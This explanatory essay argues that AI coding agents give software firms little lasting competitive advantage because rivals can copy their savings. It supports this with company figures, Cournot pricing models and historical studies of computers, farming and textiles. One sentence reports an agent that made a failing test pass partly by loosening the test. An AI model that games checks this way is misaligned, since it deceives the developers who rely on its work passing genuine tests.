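# Why AI coding tools may give firms little lasting competitive advantage

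## What does the claim say, and who could end up with the gains?

AI coding tools are programs that write, test and change other programs at a person's request. Software companies, banks, retailers and other businesses that employ programmers buy them to make software more cheaply. Some economists and scholars of business strategy expect the savings to add little to these firms' long-run profits. They reason that rivals can buy the same tools and reach the same costs, and that competition then pushes prices down until customers get most of the gain.

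The argument starts with productivity gains like those at Intercom, which sells customer-service software. In mid-2025 its managers set out to double the output of the roughly 500 people who build and run its products. Nine months later, staff were merging twice as many pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for approval) per head, and the cost of each one had halved, according to *2×*, a post by Intercom's technology chief, Darragh Curran, on the site of its AI product Fin.

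Salesforce, a much larger company that competes with Intercom in customer-service software, gave all its engineers the same tool, Anthropic's Claude Code. In April 2026 they merged 79 percent more pull requests per developer than a year earlier. In a later post about its 15,000 engineers, Salesforce reported that the year-on-year increase had reached 88.1 percent by July. If pay per developer holds steady, an 88 percent increase cuts the wage cost of each pull request by 47 percent, close to Intercom's reduction of half.

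Intercom did little to keep its method secret. Curran published the targets and results, and invited managers at similar companies to a webinar. Honeycomb, a software firm in a different line of business, set its own doubling goal in August 2025, and its founders named Curran's earlier post as the inspiration. Honeycomb later reported 2.5 times its former throughput.

The companies reported these figures themselves, and agents could raise the number of pull requests without producing more features, just by splitting work into smaller pieces. Curran concedes that the measure is imperfect, but adds that Intercom shipped more than twice as many product changes in March 2026 as in January. Companies are also catching up unevenly. The teams described in Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* merged only 19 percent more pull requests. By the same arithmetic, that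 cuts the wage cost of a change by 16 percent.

### What the tools are

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, writes and changes code, runs it and corrects its own errors with little supervision. It consists of a model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network that takes in and produces text but cannot open a file on its own. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines the harness broadly, as everything in the agent except the model. UT Austin's August 2026 lecture *Coding agent fundamentals* gives a typical pairing, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude Fable 5 as the model.

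Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a program that crashes on empty searches. The harness sends the request to the model, along with standing instructions about the project. The model replies with an action, such as searching the files or running the tests. The harness checks that its rules permit the action, has the operating system carry it out, and sends the result ("2 failed, 14 passed") back to the model. This loop repeats until the model stops requesting actions and answers the developer.

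A good harness can make a large difference. The UT Austin lecturer cites an experiment by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. Its engineers kept the model fixed, rebuilt the harness, and raised the agent's score on 89 command-line tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100. The biggest contribution came from a rule that the agent had to run a check on its work before declaring it finished. Previously, it had only reread its own code. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, says the surrounding system contributes as much to practical results as the model does. But a firm whose engineers find such a rule may not keep that advantage for long, because a rule that short is easy to copy. By 2025, Goedecke had concluded in *AI coding agents are already commoditized* that these products contain "no secret sauce".

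By February 2026 Spotify's co-chief executive was telling investors that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, reported. Developers now hand over whole jobs. At Intercom, 497 pull requests went into the live product in four weeks with an agent writing the code and a second AI system approving it. A Salesforce team moved 33 connections between programs to a new system in 13 days, a job the company had put at 231 person-days. (Its "18 times faster" divides days of labour by days on the calendar, so the saving in labour was smaller if several people worked on it.)

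People still choose the tasks and answer for the results, and they have reason to check the agents' work closely. The market guide in OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026) opens with an agent that gets a failing test to pass partly by loosening the test. EconoTimes' *Coder Says Coding Agents Are Moving Faster Than Enterprise Oversight* (2026) reports that Josh Epstein, an executive at the tool company Coder, said on December 4, 2026, that machine-written software was arriving faster than many companies could test, review and release it.

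### The claim in three steps

1. Nearly every firm that makes software can buy the tools.
2. Rivals that buy them bring their own costs down by about as much.
3. Competition among firms with lower costs brings prices down, and customers receive most of the saving.

Jay Barney, a professor of strategic management, bases his argument on the first step. In the University of Utah's *Don’t look to AI for a competitive advantage*, he argues that every firm will have to respond to AI, and that AI therefore "will not be a source of competitive advantage". Coding tools are widely available. OpenChamber's guide covers 36 that were on offer in September 2026, and although OpenChamber makes one of them, that hardly affects the count. The first step would be false if suppliers kept their best models for themselves or a few clients, or charged so much that only the largest firms could afford them.

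Barney's second argument is that everyone who asks a chatbot for seven new toothbrush ideas gets the same seven. This applies less well to coding, where an agent works on a firm's private codebase, so two firms with identical tools can get quite different results.

That makes the second step the harder one to establish, because a firm can buy a tool without saving money with it. Curran writes that most of the companies he talks to are struggling to get near the gains he thinks possible. Even inside Intercom, the top 5 percent of contributors merge six times as many pull requests as the median contributor. Rivals would fail to match the saving if some firms held a complement that others could not acquire, meaning something that makes the tools more valuable to its owner, such as private data or unusually skilled management. A lead of a few months would not refute the claim, which is about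 lasting advantage.

Rivals can use the same tools to copy one another's products. In February 2026 an engineering manager at the web-hosting company Cloudflare used an AI model to rebuild Next.js, a popular website framework developed by Vercel, a competing host. The work took under a week and about $1,100 in model fees. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner put coverage of the original's functions at 94 percent and called the result experimental. He said the approach worked because Next.js had thorough public documentation and thousands of public tests, so the agent could check its work against the original. Copiers have much less information to work from when a product's workings are private.

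According to a second-hand account in Neely (2026), *A two-year moat, copied in two weeks*, Cloudflare took two weeks to copy a decision-making model that a startup, TypeSafe AI, had taken two years to build. Neely concedes that the copier takes longer to earn revenue from the copy than to make it, because customers care about trust and about how a product fits with their other systems.

The same frictions could stop the third step. Prices may not fall if customers face high switching costs (the money, time and risk of changing supplier), or if so few sellers remain that none has much reason to undercut the rest. In May 2026 Tyler Sloat, the finance chief of Freshworks, another seller of customer-service software, told analysts that customers were getting a "CPI-type increase" at renewal, roughly in line with inflation (*FRSH Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). On the same call, the chief executive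 said Freshworks had won a hospital group from its largest competitor partly because its total cost was lower. Price competition may well reach new customers before existing ones, though one company's remarks are weak evidence.

A price can also fall in effect if the same subscription fee buys more. Intercom seems to have used its savings this way. Curran lists faster fixes and more product changes among the benefits to customers and mentions no price cut.

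### More productive and no more profitable

A firm has a competitive advantage if it can earn more than its rivals do, and the advantage is lasting if rivals try to copy it and fail. Investors call whatever protects a firm's profits from competitors a moat. Economic profit is revenue minus all costs, including the normal return the owners could have earned elsewhere, so a firm can report a profit in its accounts and have an economic profit of zero. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay.

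Suppose ten firms sell much the same booking software, each to 1,000 customers who pay $100 a year. Each customer costs a firm $40 a year in development and $60 in everything else, including the owners' normal return, so the firms make no economic profit.

One firm adopts coding agents and halves its development cost to $20, including tool fees. Its total cost is now $80 against a market price of $100, so it earns an economic profit of $20 per customer, or $20,000 a year. If the other nine firms need nine months to catch up, this competitive advantage earns the firm $15,000.

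Once the other firms catch up, each firm can win customers by charging a little less than the rest, until the price reaches $80, below which they would all lose money. Development now costs all ten firms half as much as before, but their economic profit is back at zero. Customers together pay $200,000 a year less. The surplus of a customer willing to pay up to $130 rises from $30 to $50.

A firm can raise its productivity, or output per unit of input, on its own, but its profit also depends on the price, which rivals affect. If the market price fell to $80, a firm that never bought the tools would still have costs of $100 and would lose $20 on every customer. So each firm has to adopt the tools, and none ends up richer. Cunningham argues in *Claude Code 17* that academic researchers face a similar choice. Adopting early risks a subscription fee and some time, while waiting as others adopt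 risks falling behind for good. He expects the early users' gains to disappear as everyone else learns the tool, as happened with spreadsheets.

The claim has two parts, that no firm gains a lasting advantage and that most of the gain goes to customers. The example also shows that the first can be true without the second. Suppose all ten firms reach costs of $80 but the price settles at $90. Pass-through, the share of a change in cost that shows up in the price, is then 50 percent. Every firm earns $10 per customer above the normal return, so none has an advantage over another, but customers have received only half the saving. Availability and matching are enough to rule out a lasting advantage, but customers get most of the gain only if prices also fall far enough.

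### Five possible recipients

Somebody receives the $20. The table shows what would happen in the ten-firm market if one group took all of it.

| Recipient | Form of the gain | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool suppliers | Higher fees for models and harnesses | Fees rise by $20 per customer; the price stays at $100 |
| Software firms | Profit that managers keep in the business | Costs fall to $80, the price stays at $100, and managers spend the difference on expansion |
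| Developers | Higher pay, or fewer hours for the same pay | Pay absorbs the $20; the price stays at $100 |
| Customers | A lower price, or a better product for the same money | The price falls to $80 |
| Shareholders | Dividends, share buybacks, a higher share price | Costs fall to $80, the price stays at $100, and owners collect the difference |

Separating a firm's profit from its shareholders' gains is useful here, although economists usually treat the profit as the shareholders' money. Managers decide how much profit to pay out, and share prices can move long before any profit appears. The groups that could gain also overlap, since many developers own stock in their employers.

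Real cases mix several of these outcomes. Intercom's spending on Claude Code is rising steeply, and most of the engineers who pull up its average use more than $1,000 of tokens (the units of text that suppliers bill for) a month, so Anthropic clearly gets a share of the gains. Salesforce has begun to resist giving up that share. After removing all limits on token use, it made cheaper models the default for routine work, which saved $864,000 in the first week. It is also building its harness so that it can switch model suppliers.

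At Freshworks, the visible financial gains have gone to the company and its shareholders. The company announced in May 2026 that it would cut about 11 percent of its staff, partly to use AI and automation across the business. Its adjusted operating margin rose from 18 percent in the first quarter to 24 percent in the second. By August it had spent more than $200 million that year buying back its own shares, Sloat said in Freshworks' *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2026), where he also ranked investment in growth ahead of returning cash to shareholders. It is impossible to say how much of this comes from coding agents. Sloat credited rising revenue and the restructuring, and did not single out cheaper software development.

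### Two other claims

The argument here assumes that AI coding tools produce real savings. Without them, rivals would have no gains to match, and competition would have no savings to pass on to customers. People who doubt that the tools will enrich the firms that buy them often have a different objection. Some think the tools do not work, or that they slow good developers down, which is a question about measured productivity.

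Barney thinks that AI creates value, though others disagree. He and Martin Reeves have compared it to the steam engine, the electric motor and the personal computer, which raised productivity enormously but gave few of the companies that used them a sustained advantage. Nearly every company had to adopt them. On this view, a large effect on productivity makes an advantage less likely, because competitors have to adopt the technology too.

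The three claims are easy to confuse because they all imply the same profits. In the ten-firm market, economic profit is zero both before and after the agents arrive, just as it would be if the agents were useless. Telling the cases apart requires evidence on prices, product quality, developers' pay, and tool suppliers' earnings.

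## Why would a cost saving open to every firm end up in lower prices?

The ten booking-software firms passed their whole saving on to customers because each could take the others' customers by charging slightly less. Competition is often weaker than that, because firms can't expand overnight. A software firm that wants 50,000 new customers needs people to set up their accounts and answer their questions. Economists often describe such markets with a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how many customers to serve, given what it expects the others to do, and the price settles at the level where that many customers in total will buy. This is a harder test of the claim, because a few Cournot competitors can all have the same low costs and still make a profit.

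### Three firms that just break even

Suppose three firms sell identical scheduling software. If they serve Q thousand customers in total, the price is P = 200 − Q dollars a year, so they can win more customers only at a lower price. Each customer costs a firm $80 a year in set-up, support and custom changes. Each firm also spends $900,000 a year on the product itself, however many customers it has. These costs include the owners' normal return.

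A firm that takes on another thousand customers earns its margin (the price minus $80) on each of them, but doing so lowers the price by $1, so it earns $1 less from each customer it already has. Growth stops raising profit when the gain and the loss are equal. With these numbers, that happens when q = P − c, where q is the firm's number of customers in thousands, P is the price in dollars, and c is its cost per customer in dollars.

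Three firms with a cost of $80 therefore serve 30,000 customers each. At a price of $110, each firm earns a margin of $30 per customer, or $900,000 in total, which is exactly enough to pay for the product. Economic profit is zero, so no firm has a reason to enter or leave.

The most eager customer would have paid almost $200 and the least eager exactly $110. The average customer therefore gains $45, and consumer surplus is $4.05 million a year. For any level of sales in this market, consumer surplus is Q²/2, in thousands of dollars.

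### One firm gets the saving first

Now one firm adopts coding agents, and its cost per customer falls to $40, tool fees included. Each customer is worth more to it, so it expands from 30,000 customers to 60,000. That lowers the price to $100, and its rivals shrink to 20,000 customers each. The adopter has a margin of $60 per customer and earns $2.7 million after paying $900,000 for its product. Each rival takes in $400,000 above its unit costs but also pays $900,000 for its product, so it loses $500,000. Consumer surplus rises to $5 million.

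A saving that stays with one firm can end in a higher price, because its rivals cannot keep losing money. If they could not copy the saving, one of them would close. The other would still lose about $189,000 a year competing with the adopter alone, so it would close too. The adopter would then have the market to itself and would charge $120, more than customers paid before anyone had the tools, and consumer surplus would drop to $3.2 million.

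### All three firms get it

If the rivals can buy the same tools, they have good reason to. Once all three firms have a cost of $40, each serves 40,000 customers, the price is $80 and consumer surplus is $7.2 million.

The price has now fallen by $30, compared with $10 when one firm had the saving alone. A general rule lies behind these two numbers. Adding up q = P − c for n firms and putting the total into the demand curve gives

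P = (200 + the sum of the n firms' unit costs) / (n + 1).

In a Cournot market with n firms and linear demand, the price falls by 1/(n + 1) of a dollar if one firm saves a dollar per customer, and by n/(n + 1) of a dollar if all of them do. A monopolist therefore passes on half of its saving. With three firms, the price falls by 25 cents if one firm saves the dollar and by 75 cents if all three do. With ten firms, the figures are about 9 cents and 91 cents, so a Cournot market with many firms behaves much like one in which firms undercut one another.

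These fractions depend on the straight-line demand curve. If every 1 percent cut in price instead raised sales by 2 percent, three firms that each saved $40 would lower the price by $48. Estimating pass-through in a real market therefore requires data on its prices, not just the number of competitors.

Customers can get less than 75 percent of the gain even where pass-through is 75 percent. Consumer surplus has risen by $3.15 million a year since the start. The three firms now each earn $700,000 in profit, or $2.1 million together, so customers have received 60 percent of the total gain.

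### Entry by new firms

At this stage all three firms have the tools and none has an advantage over the others, but all are richer than before. They could stay richer if something kept new firms out.

An outsider can buy the tools too, and $700,000 a year above a normal return is a good reason to enter the market. When a fourth firm enters, the price falls to $72, each firm earns $124,000 and consumer surplus reaches $8.192 million. With a fifth firm, each would lose about $189,000, so entry stops at four.

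Coding agents should also make the product itself cheaper to build and maintain. Suppose this fixed cost falls from $900,000 to $400,000. The market now has room for seven firms with 20,000 customers each. The price is $60, profit is zero again and consumer surplus is $9.8 million.

| Stage | Firms | Price | Customers (thousands) | Yearly profit per firm ($ thousands) | Consumer surplus ($ thousands) |
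|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tools | 3 | $110 | 90 | 0 | 4,050 |
| One firm cuts its unit cost to $40 | 3 | $100 | 100 | 2,700 for the adopter, −500 for each rival | 5,000 |
| All three cut their unit cost | 3 | $80 | 120 | 700 | 7,200 |
| A fourth firm enters | 4 | $72 | 128 | 124 | 8,192 |
| The fixed cost falls to $400,000 | 7 | $60 | 140 | 0 | 9,800 |

From start to finish the price has fallen by $50, although the unit cost has fallen by only $40. Each firm needs a margin large enough to pay for its product. Since its sales in thousands equal its margin in dollars, what it earns above unit costs is the margin squared, and newcomers stop arriving when that equals the fixed cost F (in thousands of dollars). So, apart from rounding to a whole number of firms,

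P = c + √F.

When products become cheaper to build, the margin firms need falls from $30 (the square root of 900) to $20 (the square root of 400), which takes an extra $10 off the price.

Fixed costs matter a great deal for software, because a firm writes a feature once and sells it to everyone. Suppose coding agents cut only the fixed cost, to $400,000, and left the cost of serving a customer at $80. With the original three firms, the price would not change. The fixed cost does not affect how many customers it is most profitable for a firm to serve, so each firm would keep the $500,000 it saved. The price would fall to $100 and profit would return to zero only after two more firms entered. If coding agents mostly reduce the cost of building products, customers get lower prices mainly because new competitors enter or threaten to.

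Customers gain from entry partly at the expense of efficiency. If entry were blocked at three firms after both savings, the price would be $80 and each firm would earn $1.2 million. Going from three firms to seven adds $2.6 million to consumer surplus but removes $3.6 million of profit, because four more firms each pay to build the same product. The claim is about who receives the gain, so it can hold even if some of the gain is wasted.

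*The Three Faces of IT Value* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1994) considers how entry affects the profits firms earn from computers. It starts from Michael Porter's point that unusual profits in a market with free entry attract newcomers, who drive prices down. An input open to every firm in such a market therefore cannot give any of them unusual profits, however productive it is. Hitt and Brynjolfsson make an exception for industries that already have a barrier to entry, such as a patent, economies of scale or privileged access to something scarce. In those industries, a technology that makes every firm more productive can raise profits, as it does for the three firms before the fourth arrives.

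A cost saving that every firm shares can even reduce their profits. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models companies that build products on AI they buy from others. When computing is expensive, a fall in its cost reduces these companies' profits, partly because it changes the prices they charge and the fees they pay to run the AI. Once computing costs drop below a certain level, further falls raise their profits. Firms therefore don't always gain from a shared saving, as the three scheduling firms did with their extra $700,000, even when they face no new competitors.

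### How fast an advantage erodes

The stages in the table follow one another instantly, but real imitation takes time, and the firm that is ahead earns extra profit until rivals catch up. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, gives a formula for this. Schumpeterian profits are the profits above a normal return that a firm earns by innovating. They are named after Joseph Schumpeter, who put innovation at the centre of economic growth.

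Nordhaus begins with a fully competitive industry in which the price equals the cost of the standard technology, C0. An innovation then lowers the cost to C1, and the innovator sets the price at

P1 = C1 + α(C0 − C1).

Here α is appropriability, the fraction of the cost saving that the innovator keeps. If the cost falls from $80 to $40 and α is 0.2, the new price is $48. The innovator keeps $8 per unit and customers get the other $32.

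The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals imitate the innovation or better products appear. Nordhaus assumes it decays at a constant yearly rate λ, so after θ years the innovator keeps a fraction αe^(−λθ) of the original saving. The share halves in a little under nine years if λ is 0.08, and in about 17 months if λ is 0.5.

Most industries see a stream of innovations, so Nordhaus also works out the profit margin they can sustain. Let h be the yearly growth of productivity, and let μ be the margin, meaning the gap between price and cost as a fraction of cost. Each year new innovations add αh to the margin. Falling costs make the existing gap larger relative to cost, which adds hμ, and imitation removes λμ. The margin holds steady when the gains and losses balance:

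αh + hμ = λμ, so μ = αh / (λ − h).

In Nordhaus's example, α is 0.2, h is 0.018 (productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year) and λ is 0.08, so the margin is 0.0036 / 0.062, or 5.8 percent. The average was lower, at 4.3 percent, in a simulation where innovations arrived irregularly.

Raising λ to 0.5 with the other parameters unchanged cuts the margin to about 0.75 percent. Innovators initially keep the same share of each saving, and productivity grows just as fast, but quick copying removes nearly nine tenths of the profit.

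Nordhaus gives reasons to expect a high λ in young technology industries. Firms enter and leave these industries easily, imitators quickly copy good ideas, and information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce. His example is the encyclopedia, which once took a large staff of scholars and editors to imitate but by 2004 cost very little to produce and distribute online. Coding agents probably raise λ further for software because they make copying cheaper, as Cloudflare's one-week rebuild of Next.js suggests. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured λ for firms that use coding agents.

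Faster innovation would raise the margin again. If productivity grew by 10 percent a year and λ were 0.5, the margin would be 5 percent, almost back to where it was. A firm that kept finding new savings could stay profitable on a series of short leads, provided that the savings were its own. Nordhaus treats improvements open to everyone, such as better weather forecasts, as gains that no producer can appropriate. A coding agent on general sale is much the same, except that it costs money. A firm that buys one has an α above zero only to the extent that it uses the agent in ways that others have not worked out.

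Nordhaus went on to estimate that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the gains from their innovations. He calls the model "just a sketch", and he assumes a value for α instead of deriving it from how firms compete. The Cournot example fills part of that gap, but it doesn't cover how long imitation takes.

### Why firms adopt the tools anyway

In the booking-software market, a firm that never bought the tools ended up losing money on every customer. The scheduling firms face the same pressure. The table shows how one firm's yearly profit, in thousands of dollars, depends on what its two rivals have done, before any new firm enters the market.

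| Rivals using the tools | Profit without the tools | Profit with the tools | Gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| One | −500 | 1,600 | 2,100 |
| Both | −800 | 700 | 1,500 |

Adopting is better in every row, so the firm can decide without guessing what its rivals will do or believing that its advantage will last. A nine-month lead is worth about $2 million if the firm is first, and adopting turns a loss of $800,000 into a profit if it is last.

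*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), which models law firms, also has a firm adopt AI when the extra operating profit covers the cost of adoption. That extra profit includes business the firm would otherwise have lost. By this test, the three scheduling firms would all pay for the tools even if adoption cost each of them another $1 million a year. Each would then lose $300,000 a year, having broken even before the tools existed. None could do better by giving up the tools, since that would cost it $800,000. Some of the saving would have gone to whoever charged the $1 million.

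Eric Clemons, a scholar of information systems, made a similar point about computers in 1991. According to Hitt and Brynjolfsson's summary, he argued that information technology had become necessary for competing but was not a source of competitive advantage.

In an essay about academic economists, Baylor University economist Scott Cunningham predicted that early users of Claude Code would lose their edge. He based this on the "zero profit condition", the rule that competitors keep entering a market until economic profit is gone. He expects the average quality of economists' research to rise even as the edge disappears. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a set of reading notes on his newsletter, dates the essay to February 10, 2026.

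According to a summary of *Claude Code 17*, Cunningham ends with a payoff matrix comparing the small cost of adopting early with the risk of being left behind in a market with about 1,400 new PhDs for about 400 tenure-track jobs. Cunningham concludes, "There is no scenario in which I am not paying for Max." Anthropic's Max subscription costs $2,400 a year. If an academic post were worth $240,000 to a candidate over a career, a year's subscription would pay for itself by raising the chance of getting one by one percentage point.

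The comparison with competing firms is inexact because lower prices bring new customers into the scheduling market, which grows from 90,000 to 140,000, while better job applications do not create academic posts. If all 1,400 candidates subscribed, they would together spend about $3.4 million a year and still be competing for the same 400 jobs. The benefits would go to Anthropic and to the people who read and use the research. Cunningham later described a similar race among authors. According to Personal Learnings, he calculated in a March 2026 essay that if journal submissions rose about fivefold while the number of published papers stayed fixed, acceptance rates would fall toward 1 percent or lower.

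The matrix also assumes that the tools help. Cunningham's essay discusses a 2025 study that suggests otherwise, run by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Experienced developers in the study worked 19 percent more slowly with AI while believing they were 20 percent faster. If that were still true of current tools, holding out would be a good strategy. But METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that coding agents save time. It covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff ran in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the results were 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent. The staff had chosen to use the agent for these tasks, so the estimates probably overstate the effect on a whole working week.

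By the end of July, Cunningham was writing that many researchers understood how dramatically coding agents had cut their marginal costs. If so, the head start of economists who adopted the tools early was already shrinking, less than six months after he predicted it would disappear.

### Assumptions that can fail

The scheduling firms sell identical products. If customers saw real differences between the products, each firm would have something closer to its own small market and would price more like a monopolist. A monopolist in the scheduling market would lower its price from $140 to $120 after a $40 saving and keep the other $20. AI can also change the products. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, a premium law firm that adopts AI lowers its costs and improves its service. Lower costs push its price down and better service pushes it up, so in the model the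 price could move either way. Price statistics may miss what customers gain from the better service.

The result depends most on the assumption that new firms can enter the market easily. If they can't, the original three firms keep $700,000 each, or $1.2 million if their fixed costs fall as well. Hitt and Brynjolfsson note that computers may help newcomers by reducing economies of scale and making it easier for customers to search for alternatives, but may also protect existing firms by letting them make their products more distinctive. In the scheduling market, coding agents make entry easier by cutting the cost of maintaining a product from $900,000 a year to $400,000. A newcomer in a real market also has to find customers and win their trust, and cheaper code may do little to help with either.

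In the example, every firm is also equally skilled with the tools. Suppose instead that one firm reaches a unit cost of $40, while its two rivals use the same tools less well and reach only $60. The price settles at $90, at which the rivals break even and the skilled firm earns $1.6 million a year. Another firm of ordinary skill would lose money by entering, so free entry does not remove this profit. The formula P = c + √F still holds, with c as the unit cost of an ordinary firm, so the price falls by the $20 that ordinary firms save. The skilled firm keeps its advantage for as long as its skill is hard to copy.

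Researchers dispute whether AI narrows or widens such gaps, and Cunningham's essays support both views. *Claude Code 17* cites studies in which the weakest workers gained most. Novice customer-support agents became 34 percent more productive with AI, compared with 14 percent for the average agent, and consultants of below-average ability improved by 43 percent. If coding agents had the same effect, lagging firms would catch up almost automatically.

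In March 2026, however, Cunningham argued that agents help most where the user is already an expert and are dangerous elsewhere, as Personal Learnings reports. Claude had confidently misdiagnosed a fault in his statistical code, and he caught the mistake only because he knew that two of the methods should have given the same answer. The support agents and consultants were also doing different work from a developer who hands a whole job to a coding agent and has to judge the result. The seven METR staff shared an employer and a tool, yet their estimated time savings differed by a factor of almost nine. Some of that spread must come from differences in their tasks, but it gives little support to the idea that two firms with the same subscription will end up with the same costs.

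## Who kept the gains from earlier technologies?

American firms were in much the same position with computers in the 1980s and early 1990s as software firms are now with coding agents. Any firm could buy computers, but some used them better than others. International Data Group, a technology publisher, surveyed large firms' computer holdings every year from 1988 to 1992. Hitt and Brynjolfsson matched the answers with the firms' accounts, which gave them 1,248 yearly observations on 367 firms. They suspected that earlier researchers disagreed about the value of computers because those researchers had studied different questions, so they used the same data to answer three separate questions.

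### Productive computers, ordinary profits

To measure productivity, Hitt and Brynjolfsson related each firm's value added (roughly, its sales minus its purchases from other firms) to its computers, other capital and labour. A firm with 1 percent more computers than a similar firm had 0.0307 percent more value added. The average firm owned $110 million of computers and had value added of $3.1 billion, so an extra $1.1 million of computers went with about $950,000 more value added a year, or 87 cents per dollar of computers. The figure for other capital was less than 9 cents. They still found a clear net gain from computers after assuming that each dollar of them cost 34 cents a year to own, a figure that is high because computers lose their value quickly.

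But firms with more computers were no more profitable than firms of similar size in the same sector and year, measured by either return on assets or return on equity. Their shareholders did slightly worse, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the five years.

The third question was how much consumers gained. The price of computing power halved between 1988 and 1992, and firms bought far more of it, which reveals how much they valued it. The gain from one year's price fall is approximately

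½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(p₀/p₁) × V,

where s is computers' share of value added in the earlier and later year, p is their price and V is total value added. For the firms in the sample, this came to $4.1 billion in 1990 and $7.5 billion in 1992.

Hitt and Brynjolfsson explain the combination with Porter's point about free entry. Their example is banking, where cash machines created a great deal of value but also helped new competitors enter and drove prices down. *Productivity without Profit?* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1996), a later version with 370 firms, reached the same conclusion.

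The evidence on profits is weaker than it looks. Hitt and Brynjolfsson calculate that if the productivity estimate is right, computers should have added about 0.7 percentage points to the return on assets. That is roughly what the average firm would have gained by keeping the entire net benefit, which was 53 cents on each of 110 million dollars, spread over about $8.35 billion of capital. But the standard error of the profit estimate was 0.95 points, so the regression would probably have missed the gain even if firms had kept all of it. Hitt and Brynjolfsson themselves call such models "comparatively blunt instruments".

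The consumer estimate has a different weakness. Firms bought the computers, so the formula measures what firms gained from cheaper computing. To estimate what their customers gained, the researchers rely on a theoretical result that competitive industries pass such gains on. The researchers did not look at the prices the firms charged. Their study is good evidence that computers raised productivity, but it is compatible both with customers getting the benefit and with firms keeping a sizeable part of it.

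### Two percent for the innovators

Nordhaus used data on the American economy, excluding farming, to estimate how much innovators keep of what their innovations save. If they keep much of it, profit margins should rise when productivity grows quickly and shrink when it grows slowly. He compared margins with productivity growth using official figures for 1948 to 2001, measuring the margin as the income of capital owners divided by total costs. He then used the formulas in the previous section to calculate the innovators' share from the strength of this relationship.

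He did this in eight ways, for instance with yearly figures and with ten-year averages. His estimates of the first-year share ranged from 5.9 to 10.4 percent, and he settled on about 7 percent.

Nordhaus could not estimate both the innovator's initial share and how fast it erodes from the same data, so he assumed that it erodes by 20 percent a year, which fits the rate at which owners stop renewing their patents. On these figures, an innovator who saves the economy a dollar a year keeps 7 cents at first, less than 6 cents a year later and less than 1 cent after ten years, while the economy still saves the whole dollar each year. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year and future profits are discounted at 10 percent a year, innovators capture 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations.

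The assumed rate of erosion matters a great deal for the first-year share and much less for total profits, as Nordhaus's alternative estimates show.

| Assumed erosion per year | First-year share kept by innovators | Innovators' profit as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5–5.2% | 0.22–0.79% |
| 20% | 5.9–10.4% | 0.42–0.74% |
| 30% | 9.9–15.7% | 0.45–0.72% |
| 40% | 13.7–20.9% | 0.47–0.71% |

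The historical record limits how much innovators could have earned in total. If profits from each innovation fade faster, innovators must have started with a larger share of its value to earn the same total. Across all his estimates, innovators captured between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of the total value.

These are profits above a normal return, so they do not mean research was unprofitable. They are also averaged across very different industries. Nordhaus notes that drug companies appear to capture a substantial fraction of the value of new products, while farmers have had very rapid productivity growth without correspondingly high profits.

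Nordhaus's estimate bears more directly on customers' share of the gains than on competitive advantage. It covers the profits of nearly all American business, so it includes firms that used new technology as well as those that invented it, and together they kept little of the gains. But if one firm prospered at its rivals' expense, the gains and losses would largely cancel in the total. The method also cannot separate lower prices from higher wages, since neither adds to capital owners' income. Nordhaus concludes that consumers received most of the benefit, but some of it may have reached them as higher wages.

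### Farms and textile mills

In 1958, the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a "treadmill" on which farmers could become more productive without becoming richer. A single farmer is too small to affect the price of maize, so the only way to earn more is to produce it more cheaply. The first farmers to adopt a new method sell at the old price and earn extra profit. As others follow, the harvest grows and the price drops. The remaining farmers then have to adopt the method just to keep their incomes from falling, and by that time another new method has arrived.

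Teigen writes in *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure* that prices and incomes in American farming fell because technology expanded supply faster than demand grew. Many farmers escaped this pressure by leaving farming. The United States has lost two-thirds of its farms since 1920, but Gardner (2006) writes in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* that the farms still operating in 2000 had far more income and wealth than those of the supposed golden age before 1920, even relative to the rest of the population.

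So a treadmill need not leave the survivors poor. Their higher incomes may only be a normal return on more land and machinery, in which case economic profit could still be close to zero. But whether a family was among the third that stayed still mattered greatly to that family.

Warren Buffett saw a similar process as chairman of Berkshire Hathaway, which owned textile mills in New England until it closed them in 1985. In his *Chairman's Letter* for that year, he wrote that managers regularly proposed new machinery to cut costs. By the standard tests, these proposals usually promised better returns than similar spending at the company's very profitable candy and newspaper businesses. The returns never came because competitors were buying the same machinery, which Buffett compared to everyone at a parade standing on tiptoe to see better. Once enough companies had the machinery, their lower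 costs led to lower prices throughout the industry.

Burlington Industries, the largest American textile company, invested about $3 billion between 1964 and 1985 to stay competitive. That was more than $200 for each share that had cost $60 in 1964. By 1985 a $60 holding was worth $68, while consumer prices had more than tripled.

Berkshire's machinery had cost about $13 million and was still usable, but it sold for $163,122. Looms the company had bought for $5,000 each in 1981 sold for scrap at $26 each.

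Buffett attributes much of the trouble to foreign mills that paid a small fraction of the American minimum wage, so cost-cutting by domestic rivals does not explain the whole loss. By contrast, Berkshire's candy, newspaper and furniture businesses together earned $72 million before tax in 1985, up from about $8 million fifteen years earlier, with only about $40 million of extra capital. See's Candies sold far more per shop than any competitor Buffett knew of, and customers who wanted See's could not get it from a rival with newer equipment.

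### Carr and his critics

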